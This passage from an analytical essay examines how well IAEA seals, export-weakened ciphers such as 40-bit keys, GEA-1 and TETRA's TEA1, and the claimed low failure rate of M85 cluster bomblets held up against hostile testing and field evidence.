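The history of the metal seal supports the complaint about careless borrowing. US engineers developed it for domestic use, where the guards and the owners were on the same side, and the IAEA adopted it later. Staff at US national laboratories said the seal had been modified before the IAEA adopted it, but Johnston's team examined the modified version and found the changes "very minor". Johnston (2001) likewise judged in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* that few seals seemed designed with disarmament in mind.

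Inspectors also sometimes have to watch while the plant's own staff attach or remove the seal, because a government may not want foreigners touching its containers. Johnston and Maerli knew of no seal at the time that was designed to account for an installer with a hidden motive.

Workload may also be a reason to let operators handle seals. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), from Sandia National Laboratories, considers Sweden's planned underground repository for spent fuel, where casks would need sealing and unsealing about once a day for decades. Sending inspectors for every seal would overburden the agency, so the researchers looked for seals that the operators could apply, verify and remove.

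In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, Johnston and Warner call the use of seals largely "security theater", the security writer Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer without doing much to stop an attacker. They list 25 warning signs, such as great confidence in a device that no hostile tester has examined, or the lack of a clearly defined adversary. They judge that 16 of these often apply to a typical nuclear seal program, compared with six for the rule that nobody may be alone with certain nuclear materials.

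This scoring is weak evidence against seals, much weaker than the tests. Johnston and Warner drew up the list after years of defeating seals and then applied it themselves, and they concede that others might score it differently. Some of the signs on the list, such as strong political backing and a very difficult task, would also fit a good measure.

Johnston and Warner also grant that security theater can reassure the public while engineers work on something better, and that it may deter attackers for a while. They think its greatest value for treaties may be in giving inspectors an excuse to enter a plant, look around and talk to the staff. This access is valuable, but a government could offer it without anyone pretending that the seals were secure.

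### One layer among several

The best defense of the IAEA's practice is that a government considering cheating has to worry about more than one seal. The agency relies on the risk of early detection to deter cheating, and a seal can add to that risk even if it can be beaten.

Suppose that checking a seal has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing tampering. A government that opens a single container will probably go undetected. But if it has to open 20 containers to collect enough material, and the chances are independent, the probability that checking the seals will reveal tampering on at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 percent.

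However, the chances of detection may not be independent. A government that has found a reliable way to defeat one seal can use it on every other seal of the same design, just as a constant bias in seismic readings would have helped a cheater in every test. In the extreme case, opening 20 containers is hardly riskier than opening one.

The IAEA also combines seals with other equipment. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes cameras, unattended radiation monitors, electronic seals and laser systems that detect movement into a storage area. If a seal and a camera each had a one-in-ten chance of catching an intruder and failed independently, together they would have a 19 percent chance. But the agency also uses seals to protect its equipment from tampering, so if someone can defeat those seals, the instruments behind them become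 less trustworthy too. In 2003 Johnston and Maerli considered the protection of cameras in such places a largely unsolved problem.

The agency reports that its cameras, monitors and electronic seals were available more than 99.9 percent of the time in the year to June 2025. This is impressive, especially as some of the equipment was in Ukraine, where inspectors had trouble reaching the plants. But the figure only measures whether the equipment was working, and someone can deceive a device that is working perfectly.

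Remeasuring the material is a more independent check, because someone who removes uranium from a cask and restores the seal still leaves less uranium inside. If inspectors reopen and remeasure some sealed containers at random, the government cannot know which deceptions will go undetected. The drawback is the extra work, since seals are useful mainly because they spare inspectors from remeasuring.

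The claim that an intact seal is enough to show that nobody has touched the material proved too optimistic. A team at a US government laboratory published the first broad evidence against it about 28 years after the inspection at West Valley. The laboratory was outside the IAEA, although the agency had asked the team for advice by 1997.

A weaker claim is that seals, cameras and measurements together make cheating risky enough to deter most governments. If true, this claim would still justify a system in which inspectors are usually absent, but it remains disputed. Johnston's team tested seals, not whole inspection systems. A mock theft from a sealed, filmed and audited store would provide better evidence.

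The risk of early detection depends on inspectors being able to return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

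In late October 2026, inspectors had still not had access to Iran's main sites, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), an AFP report reprinted by nuclear-news. Iran therefore did not need to defeat any seals to keep the agency from knowing what was happening there for 16 months. When inspectors return, they may have trouble telling whether a broken seal indicates diversion or bomb damage.

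### The new seal

The IAEA has been looking for a better seal for years. Some forty years after introducing its metal seal, it publicly asked for ideas, including ways for inspectors to authenticate a seal on the spot without breaking it. In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), agency staff described the difficulty of balancing cost, security and ease of use while replacing a seal that had become "ingrained into the culture of Safeguards".

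The IAEA demonstrated its field-verifiable passive seal in 2022. The seal is made of aluminum and polycarbonate and needs no tools, batteries or maintenance. Its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces. An inspector checks the seal with a handheld reader and compares it with reference photographs. The reader also records where and when the seal was attached and by whom, which inspectors used to track by hand.

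The main advantage of checking seals on site is that an inspector who finds signs of tampering can ask questions and measure the contents immediately. With the metal seal, the tampering might be discovered only after the seal is back in Vienna. Checking on site also saves the agency a good deal of paperwork and laboratory time. But it moves the decisive check from the agency's building to a site that the inspected state controls, so the agency has to protect the reader and its software as carefully as the seal.

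The IAEA calls the new seal more secure and says the etched patterns ensure that nobody can copy or replace the parts without detection. Without hostile testing, the record of earlier seals does not justify so strong a claim. New sealing systems normally go through a vulnerability assessment before the agency deploys them, but the public descriptions of this one give no results. The agency has good reasons to keep the details private, but an overall result, such as how many times testers tried to defeat the seal and how many of those attempts inspectors missed, would be less sensitive and would let other governments judge how much to rely on it.

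Adoption has been slow. The IAEA produced a few of the new seals for early use in 2022, planned to expand from 2023, and intends eventually to replace all the metal ones. In August 2025 it reported that the new seal "continues to gradually replace" its predecessor, but gave no number. By then, a new electronic seal had reached eight facilities in four countries. Laser curtains, which monitor a whole storage area so that inspectors need not seal each cask, had reached five facilities by the end of 2024.

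## Encryption weakened for export

Unlike the IAEA, which wants seals that nobody can defeat, the US government in the 1990s wanted encryption that its own intelligence agencies could break but other attackers could not. It let companies sell encryption abroad if the keys were short enough, and European engineers designed weakened ciphers for phones and radios so that manufacturers could export those too. By the mid-1990s the short keys were already failing to protect customers, but some of the weakened products stayed in use for another 20 years or more.

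### What a bit is worth

Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of values an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, times as many.

When the cost of computing halves, an attacker with the same budget can try twice as many keys in the same time, which has the same effect as removing one bit from the key. If the cost halves every 18 months, as Blaze and colleagues assumed in 1995, then after 24 years finding a 56-bit key costs no more than finding a 40-bit key did at the start, because the 56-bit key is 16 bits longer.

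The advertised key length can also be misleading, because some ciphers process a long key in a way that leaves far fewer possibilities. Cryptographers therefore distinguish between a key's nominal length and its effective length. An 80-bit key with an effective length of 32 bits has only about 4.3 billion possible values, 1/256 as many as an ordinary 40-bit key.

### The two claims behind the export rules

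Until 1996 the United States treated most encryption products as munitions and restricted their export, though Americans could send encrypted messages abroad. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that most products with keys longer than 40 bits stayed on the State Department's list of weapons, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had strong influence over export licenses. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the period from the think tank New America, reports that officials usually refused to license longer keys but were more lenient with products that protected financial data.

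The rules depended on two technical claims. One was that a product could be weak enough for the NSA to break and still protect its foreign buyers. The other was that controls on American companies could keep strong encryption from spreading abroad.

The first claim had some basis. In the 1995 estimates by Blaze and colleagues, an intelligence agency with $300 million to spend could find keys about 90 million times as fast as a hacker with a $400 circuit board, so some key length would stop the hacker but not the agency. But 40 bits was too short to stop even a small business, which could have found a key in 12 minutes.

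A 64-bit key would have come much closer. It has 256 times as many possible values as a 56-bit key, so on the same estimates the small business would have needed about 390 years, a company with $10 million about a day, and the agency 51 minutes.

This calculation also suggests why the limit was lower. The agency could find about 28 keys a day at 51 minutes per key, but 5,000 a second at 40 bits. A 40-bit limit makes sense for an agency that wants to sift through large amounts of traffic, but it is much lower than the agency would need to read the messages of a few known targets.

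### From 40 bits to no limit

In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached an agreement with the U.S. government that gave quick export approval to products using either of two approved ciphers with keys no longer than 40 bits. Large companies such as Microsoft and Lotus made separate foreign versions of their products with weaker encryption or none. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad.

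In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the 40-bit key to a message encrypted by Netscape's export software. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. Both used computers their institutions already owned, so an attacker's budget was a poor measure of the attacker's ability to break keys.

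Keys of 56 bits lasted only slightly longer. The US government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977 for unclassified data, used keys of this length. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine built for less than $250,000. Blaze and colleagues had estimated that an attacker with $300,000 would need only three hours, but the machine still showed that governments were not the only ones who could break DES. In January 1999 the same machine, with help from volunteers' computers, took less than a day.

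The government relaxed its rules in steps. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. It also began to let companies export products with longer keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In September 1998 it stopped requiring a license or this promise for 56-bit products, two months after the foundation showed that such keys were unsafe. Kehl and colleagues report that an official advisory committee recommended 128 bits in August 1999 because online commerce had already settled on that length. New rules in January 2000 removed nearly all limits on exports to non-government customers outside sanctioned countries.

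About three years after the 1992 arrangement, outsiders publicly refuted the claim that 40-bit products could protect foreign customers. The claim was too optimistic about the customers' security, but its failure did not set back the NSA, which only needed the keys to be weak.

The government also tried to avoid the conflict between strength and access with the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The chip would give telephone users a strong cipher, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, which they would combine when the police had legal authority to listen. A panel of outside experts reviewed the secret cipher and estimated that 36 years would pass before breaking it cost as little as breaking DES did then. This estimate follows from applying the 18-month rule to the chip's 80-bit keys, which were 24 bits longer than DES keys. But in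 mid-1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the strong encryption while shutting the government out. The flaw was in the access mechanism, so the claim that mattered most to the police failed about a year after the announcement. Companies and privacy groups already opposed the chip, and it was never widely adopted.

### Whether the controls bought time

The governments' best argument is that even a temporary advantage was worth having. Each year they delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, intelligence agencies could read foreign traffic for another year. Governments now make a similar argument for export controls on AI chips.

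There is some evidence for the delay. Kehl and colleagues, who strongly oppose such controls, agree that many companies exported weaker products or stayed out of foreign markets. Some could not afford to maintain two versions and sold the weak one to Americans too. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so the rules probably left a good deal of ordinary traffic readable for much of the 1990s.

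Researchers at George Washington University found in June 1999 that more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products, which were on average about as good as American ones. The survey counted suppliers, not users, so it does not show that the average foreigner had strong encryption. But anyone who wanted it could get it, and criminals and hostile governments had more reason than most people to look for it.

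The claim that export controls could contain strong encryption therefore failed. The narrower claim that they could delay its everyday use by several years is plausible and could still have supported the rule. This claim remains disputed because the amount of useful intelligence the delay produced is secret.

The costs are also uncertain. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, projected that the controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The government abandoned most of them before anyone could test the forecast. The controls also caused harm that took much longer to appear and fell partly on Americans.

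### Export modes left on the web

The software that secures web connections dates from the mid-1990s, when its designers had to allow for export versions. They gave browsers and websites an export mode with weak keys, for use when one side of a connection supported nothing stronger. *FREAK Attack*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that the mode outlasted the export rules because some software still depended on it.

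In 2015 and 2016, researchers disclosed three flaws, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that made these remnants dangerous for people with modern software. In each case, an attacker with access to the network could exploit the old weak encryption to undermine a connection that should have been strongly encrypted.

FREAK, for example, exploited 512-bit keys for RSA, a cipher with one public key and one secret key. RSA keys must be much longer than the keys discussed so far because attackers can use the mathematical relationship between the two keys instead of trying every possible key. Breaking a 512-bit RSA key took a very large computation in the 1990s, but by 2015 it took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing.

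Most of the figures in the table come from *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, a talk by Adrian, a member of the teams that found Logjam and DROWN. The estimate for popular sites exposed to FREAK comes from Princeton CITP. "Trusted sites" are those with security certificates that browsers accept.

| Flaw | Made public | Popular sites exposed | All trusted sites exposed | Trusted sites still exposed later |
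|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | about 12% | 36.7% | 6.5% after a week |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 8.5% | 3.4% | not given |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 25% | 22% | 16% after 25 days |

The FREAK figures count sites that still offered the weak keys, but the attack worked only if the visitor's browser was also vulnerable. On a test site set up after the disclosure, about 18 percent of page loads came from vulnerable browsers, though the visitors were not a representative sample. All these percentages measure exposure, and nobody knows how many people lost data, because an attacker can decrypt a connection without leaving a trace.

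DROWN exposed the largest share of popular sites, although it relied on a protocol that designers had replaced after a year. About 10 percent of trusted sites still supported the protocol themselves in 2016. The rest of the 22 percent were exposed because their owners used the same key on another server that supported it, so a site could be at risk even after its own server had dropped the protocol.

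FREAK depended on programming errors as well as the export rules, and site owners could have switched off the export mode years earlier. Still, Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers drafted the protocol. The NSA's public website was among those exposed. It held no secrets, but its exposure shows how little control a government has over who ends up using a weakened product.

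### Secret ciphers for phones and radios

The label on a web browser with 40-bit keys showed the key length, but buyers of European phones and radios had no such warning because the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) kept the designs of several ciphers secret.

The GEA-1 cipher encrypted email and web traffic on mobile phones from the late 1990s. A 1998 requirements document stated that it had to be exportable, according to *Security With an In-Built Vulnerability*, an interview with researchers who later studied the cipher, published by the German research group CASA. GEA-1 took a 64-bit key but had an effective strength of only 40 bits. Its evaluators nevertheless judged it adequate against eavesdropping, given the export restrictions.

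By then Doligez and Goldberg had each publicly cracked 40-bit keys, so "adequate" is hard to defend as a claim about security. It makes more sense as a claim that the cipher was as strong as the export rules allowed. A customer who heard only the word "adequate" could not have known which was meant.

Outside researchers could not check GEA-1 until an anonymous source gave them the design. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) compares the odds of the weakness arising by chance to those of winning the German lottery twice in a row, and concludes that the designers put it there on purpose. Phone makers should have removed GEA-1 by 2013, but the researchers found it in then-current Android phones and iPhones. They thought it no longer posed a serious threat, because most traffic had moved to newer networks and most apps added their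 own encryption. It is unknown whether anyone used the weakness while it was still a serious threat.

The other case is TETRA, a radio system that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. ETSI offered four ciphers for different customers. One of them, TEA1, was meant for commercial use and easy export, and it became common in pipelines, railways and power grids. Its stated key length was 80 bits.

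Crypto Museum's *TEA1* reports that engineers at Philips developed the cipher in 1996 and 1997, and that other members of ETSI's expert group evaluated it. According to one of the developers, the specification required them to cut the key to an effective 32 bits so that governments would approve exports. The reduction was obvious from the code, but only people who had signed a confidentiality agreement had access to it.

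The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue extracted the TEA1 cipher from a radio and published its findings in July 2023. Finding the key took about a minute on an ordinary laptop. The firm called the reduction in effective key length a deliberate backdoor.

Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, defended the design in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He objected to the word "backdoor" and said ETSI would have preferred a stronger key but could not have exported it. Customers who needed more security could choose another cipher, if export rules allowed it, or add a second layer of encryption. ETSI also said radio manufacturers knew the key had been reduced and could have told their customers. Murgatroyd thought a 32-bit key had probably been strong enough 25 years earlier, but that computers had since become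 powerful enough to break it.

The part about export rules is credible and fits what the GEA-1 researchers found. The claim that 32 bits was once enough is much weaker. On the 1995 estimates, the hacker with the $400 circuit board needed five hours to break a 40-bit key, so a 32-bit key would have taken about 70 seconds. The hacker would first have needed the cipher's secret design, but that means customers were relying on that secrecy rather than on the key they had paid for. Murgatroyd also conceded that customers who did not know about the reduction could not easily judge their risk.

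Murgatroyd pointed out that there was no evidence of attacks on TETRA. But as with web connections, a successful eavesdropper would leave little evidence, and an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep its access secret. Herley's problem applies here too, since years without a known break-in cannot show that a system is secure.

In August 2025 Midnight Blue reported that one version of an end-to-end encryption product for TETRA radios reduced its 128-bit key to an effective 56 bits. Murgatroyd had recommended this kind of product as a second layer of protection. An industry association, not ETSI, had specified the system, but a customer who followed the advice could have ended up with two layers of weakened encryption.

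ETSI introduced three new TETRA ciphers in 2022. Alich, Askeland and colleagues note in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that one of them takes a 192-bit key with an effective length of 56 bits. US export rules still use a 56-bit threshold, although a nonprofit found a 56-bit key in less than three days in 1998.

### What secrecy prevented

ETSI kept the ciphers secret on the advice of governments, which cited national security. Murgatroyd argued that obscurity also helps maintain security. Secrecy does add an obstacle, because an attacker first has to extract the cipher from a radio. But the governments and criminal groups most likely to attack a power grid can buy a radio and take it apart, while the cost and legal risk are more likely to deter independent researchers.

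A secret cipher can still be sound. Alich and colleagues analyzed TEA3, which ETSI made for police and emergency services outside Europe, and found design choices so odd that they looked for a hidden weakness, but they could not turn any of those choices into a practical attack. When Midnight Blue first raised doubts about the cipher, Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers, who said the oddity did no harm. They appear to have been right, but outsiders had little reason to believe them until the design was public.

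DES is a useful comparison because its design was public from the start. The National Research Council recounts that the NSA recommended changes to IBM's original version, and critics suspected that these changes had weakened the cipher. Cutting the key from 128 bits to 56 clearly weakened it, but some of the other changes strengthened it against a type of attack that few people outside the agency knew about at the time. Independent cryptographers could eventually credit the NSA for those improvements and blame it for the short key because they could examine the whole design.

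ETSI published its TETRA ciphers in 2024, two years after Midnight Blue had extracted the older ones. Correction took about 26 years for TEA1, measured from design to public disclosure, and about 23 years for GEA-1. It took three years for the 40-bit limit, which was public.

### The disclosures of December 2026

The export ciphers were weak on purpose, but in December 2026 governments and companies announced weaknesses in cryptography that people had chosen because they thought it was strong.

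On December 2, the NSA (2026) urged the operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It cited discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government about systems now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA's accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use.

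Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, but they do not affect the new US post-quantum standards. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

This differs from how 40-bit keys expired. Designers can predict roughly when cheaper computers will make a key too short, and can lengthen it in advance, but they can't predict when someone will make a mathematical discovery. Blaze and colleagues warned in 1995 that it was rash to assume nobody would find a shortcut, and extra bits may offer little protection against one.

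New designs are not automatically safer either. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Public review worked as intended for HAWK, since the weakness was found before anyone depended on the method.

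The December findings are much harder to assess because the companies are withholding their methods and none of the statements names the affected algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the experts who know the details are apparently sworn to secrecy, while the US agency responsible for civilian standards has issued only one statement, with no technical content. Outsiders have to take both the warning and the reassurance on trust, as they did with claims about denatured plutonium in 1946.

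The companies have a better excuse for secrecy than ETSI had. Publishing the details now would help attackers before users can switch, whereas TEA1's customers went decades without knowing they should switch. But this excuse weakens once the affected systems have been replaced, and the companies should then publish their full findings so that cryptographers can check them.

Switching late also does harm that cannot be undone. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read once they can, so a cipher has to stay secure for as long as the data it protects must stay secret. The agency wants new systems to have enough memory and processing power to run different algorithms later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise treats the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

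How quickly a weakened cipher can be removed depends heavily on where it is. After the FREAK disclosure, the share of trusted websites offering the weak keys fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent in a week, because site owners could disable them by changing a setting. GEA-1 was built into phone chips, and it was still in them eight years after manufacturers were supposed to have removed it.

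## Cluster munitions with a claimed 1 percent failure rate

An unexploded bomblet is even harder to withdraw from use than a cipher built into a phone chip, because somebody has to find and destroy it before anyone else touches it. When governments negotiated a ban on cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008, some wanted to exempt bomblets with a claimed failure rate of about 1 percent. That figure came from firing tests. Researchers who counted the duds that the best-known of these bomblets had left in southern Lebanon found a failure rate of about 10 percent.

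### Why duds led to a ban

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called bomblets, over a wide area. Armies value cluster munitions because one can hit many targets. Critics object that the bomblets fall on soldiers and civilians alike, and that many fail to explode and can kill people decades later. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) cites a count of more than 24,800 deaths and injuries since the 1960s, three-quarters of them from unexploded remnants.

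The problem became acute during the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) reports that Israel fired roughly four million bomblets into southern Lebanon in 34 days. The center coordinating mine clearance there estimated that about a quarter had failed, which would mean about a million duds.

That November, Norway announced talks on a new treaty, and within about a year more than 90 countries had joined them. Nearly all were willing to ban the older types. They disagreed about newer bomblets with a self-destruct device, a backup that is supposed to set off the bomblet if it fails to explode on landing. Some governments wanted to exempt any bomblet with such a device, and others wanted the exemption to also require a maximum failure rate, such as 1 percent.

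There was a serious argument for the exemption. At a 1 percent failure rate, the bombardment of Lebanon would have left 40,000 duds instead of a million. Armies could also have kept a weapon that many considered essential. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), US officials argued that without cluster munitions, most armies would fire more massed artillery and rockets and probably destroy more infrastructure. But the case for the exemption depended on the new bomblets failing as rarely as claimed.

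### The tests behind the M85

The M85, made by the state-owned Israel Military Industries, was the model for the exemption. Governments on both sides of the argument regarded it as the best bomblet of its kind, and it was the only self-destructing bomblet that anyone had documented in combat.

British commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74 percent when their forces fired the M85 in Iraq in 2003. This figure matches the result of Britain's acceptance tests, which Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions* quotes from an official letter. The tests recorded 22 failures among 2,940 bomblets, a small sample for such a precise claim. If bomblets fail independently, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.1 percent.

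A larger British test, at a Norwegian range in September 2005, found a failure rate of 2.3 percent. The defense ministry then pooled the two results and reported 1.9 percent. Norway also owned M85s, and in 2004 it had told other governments that it would accept a failure rate of no more than 1 percent "regardless the terrain in the target area". The rate in its own large test in 2006 was slightly above that limit.

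The table compares these tests with the later field count in Lebanon. The last column shows how many duds 100,000 bomblets would leave at each rate. Britain fired close to 100,000 M85s in Iraq.

| Trial | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate | Duds per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British acceptance tests | 2,940 | 22 | 0.7% | about 750 |
| British test in Norway, 2005 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% | about 2,300 |
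| Norwegian test, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% | about 1,100 |
| Three sites in Lebanon | 392 | 42 | 10.7% | about 10,700 |

At a 1 percent failure rate, 100,000 bomblets leave 1,000 duds. At 10 percent, they leave 10,000. A farmer has to stay off the land in either case, but at the higher rate there are ten times as many duds to find.

Some claims were lower still because they counted only "hazardous" duds, meaning those whose firing mechanism was fully armed. Israel Military Industries put this rate at 0.06 percent for the M85. King and colleagues give an example in which 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, 35 of them armed, so the failure rate is 7 percent but the "hazardous" rate is 0.7 percent. Germany proposed a rule based on the "hazardous" rate, which many more weapons could have passed.

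Norwegian defense researchers expected to confirm that unarmed duds were safe. They subjected 133 of these duds to forces like those of rough handling or transport, and 32 exploded, including 18 of the 93 M85s. A rule that excluded unarmed duds would therefore have left out many that could kill.

### Counting duds in southern Lebanon

Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer who ran the consultancy C King Associates, carried out the field study with Ove Dullum of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and campaigned for the ban.

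Calculating a failure rate requires the number of duds and the number of bomblets fired. Israel had not released its firing data, so the researchers had to work out how many were fired from evidence on the ground. They identified 19 places where M85s had landed and studied six in detail. At four of these, a specially trained team searched the surface and the soil below. The researchers also counted duds that others had already removed, if they could establish where each one had been.

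The team then looked for empty shell casings, detached shell parts and impact marks to determine how many shells, each carrying 49 bomblets, had opened over each site. At one site, three shells had opened normally, dropping 147 bomblets, and the team accounted for 17 duds, or 11.5 percent. The other two sites with firm results had dud rates of 12.2 percent and at least 9.6 percent.

When in doubt, the researchers usually chose the assumption that favored the M85. They assumed four shells at the third site, although they thought three more likely. Assuming three would have raised the rate to about 13 percent. They also excluded shells that had failed to open properly. At one site, three such shells left 43 duds, and including them would have doubled the site's failure rate to 25 percent. The exclusion makes sense for judging the bomblet but understates the danger to people living nearby.

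The main weakness is the choice of sites. Mine clearers only reported places where they had found duds, so the researchers would never have heard of a strike that left none. This could make the M85 look worse than it was, but the effect is too small to explain the result. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, a single shell would leave no duds about 61 percent of the time. The remaining shells would leave an average of 1.3 duds each, which would look like a failure rate of about 2.6 percent, far below 10 percent.

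Three sites are too few, however, to establish an average for the whole war, and the researchers did not claim otherwise. One clearance group estimated a failure rate of only 1.5 to 3 percent at another site, though it expected a fuller search to turn up more duds. Østern's *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities* reports that the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment thought 5 to 10 percent likely. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert remembered usually finding two or three duds per shell in Iraq, and sometimes four, which is a failure rate of 4 to 8 percent, but nobody there had kept systematic records.

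Norway's foreign ministry, which was leading the push for a treaty, paid for the study and so had an interest in the outcome. But Norway had M85s in its arsenal and had publicly vouched for their reliability, so the result embarrassed its armed forces. The evidence is strong enough to reject a 1 percent failure rate, but not to choose confidently between, say, 6 and 12 percent.

### Why the test range was misleading

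The Norwegian range was flat and covered in hard gravel, which makes bomblets designed to explode on impact more likely to go off. Soft soil, snow and vegetation can cushion the landing. Test crews handled the ammunition carefully and did not work under fire. They stopped for a day when noise from high winds interfered with the microphones that recorded the explosions.

Because the ground was hard, the tests also provided very little evidence about the self-destruct device, which was the reason for the proposed exemption. In 2006 nearly all of the 9,408 bomblets exploded on landing, so the device was tested only 35 times, working 26 times and failing nine. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11 percent. The low overall figure therefore mostly reflected how well the bomblets worked on gravel, and 35 trials are too few to establish how reliable the device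 was.

The average failure rates also didn't show some of the variation. The rate was 1.47 percent with the most powerful propellant charge used in the Norwegian test. Israeli guns could fire the same type of shell with a stronger charge, but nobody outside the Israeli military knew which charges it had used in Lebanon.

These explanations are plausible but do not fully account for a tenfold gap. King and colleagues describe conditions in Lebanon as favorable, with mostly hard ground, good weather, well-kept ammunition and professional gun crews facing no return fire. If so, soft soil and battlefield stress cannot have caused most of the extra failures. About half the duds from shells that opened normally in Lebanon were armed, compared with about one in ten in the Norwegian test, so the backup also failed more often than in the test.

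More realistic tests would help, but somebody would have to search mud, snow or dense undergrowth for live explosives after each one. There are also far too many combinations of soil, weather, age and handling to test them all. The Los Alamos tests of seals had the opposite bias, since they favored the attacker. It is also unclear how closely the benchmarks used for AI models resemble actual use.

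The claimed failure rate of about 1 percent was too optimistic for combat. It was roughly true on a gravel range, but a claim limited to those conditions could not have justified an exemption meant to protect farmers. The correction was published about four years after British commanders had relied on a figure of 0.74 percent in Iraq, and by then the figure may already have done some harm. King and colleagues cite an earlier Human Rights Watch report that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces into taking less care.

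The M85 still failed much less often than the older American bomblets that Israel also used, although the researchers could not tell how much of the difference was due to the self-destruct device. Replacing every older bomblet with an M85 might have reduced the duds in Lebanon from a million to about 400,000. Opponents of the exemption argued that legal approval could lead armies to use more cluster munitions, which would cancel some of the benefit.

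### A treaty based on design features

The governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on May 30, 2008, without an exemption for self-destruct devices or low failure rates. The text published by the United Nations covers weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Apart from special cases such as flares and air defense weapons, a munition escapes the ban only if it has all five of these features:

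- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Governments can apply the first two conditions to the M85 without test-firing it. A shell with 49 bomblets of about 300 grams each is banned, whatever its manufacturer says about reliability. A failure-rate rule would have required governments to agree on test conditions and sample sizes, publish results they usually keep secret, and decide whether to accept a weapon that did well on average but badly on soft ground.

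The other three conditions are harder to check. An inspector can confirm that a weapon has a self-destruction mechanism without learning how often it works, and a buyer may need the design documents to know what a sensor can detect. King and colleagues note that sensor-guided submunitions are too expensive to test in the numbers needed for a reliable estimate. The treaty therefore still contains the untested engineering claim that weapons with these features cause little lasting danger.

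The cap on the number of submunitions limits the damage if that claim is wrong. Even at a 10 percent failure rate, a munition with nine submunitions would leave fewer than one dud on average, while an M85 shell would leave about five. The encryption rules had no similar backup when a cipher's effective key was shorter than its stated one.

Rules of this kind can also ban too much. If somebody invented a small bomblet that almost never failed in combat, the convention would still ban it. Supporters accept this partly because even a perfectly reliable cluster munition would spread explosions over a wide area, which they object to as well as the duds.

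The convention has 112 states parties. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any of them since the convention's adoption. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. Separate talks that included major military powers ended in 2011 without an agreement.

The United States kept a failure-rate rule instead. In 2008 the Pentagon ordered that after 2018 its forces could use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. In 2017, with too few replacements available, it let commanders keep using the older weapons in emergencies. It also changed the rule so that new purchases must either meet the 1 percent standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the risk from duds.

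### Newer claims of low failure rates

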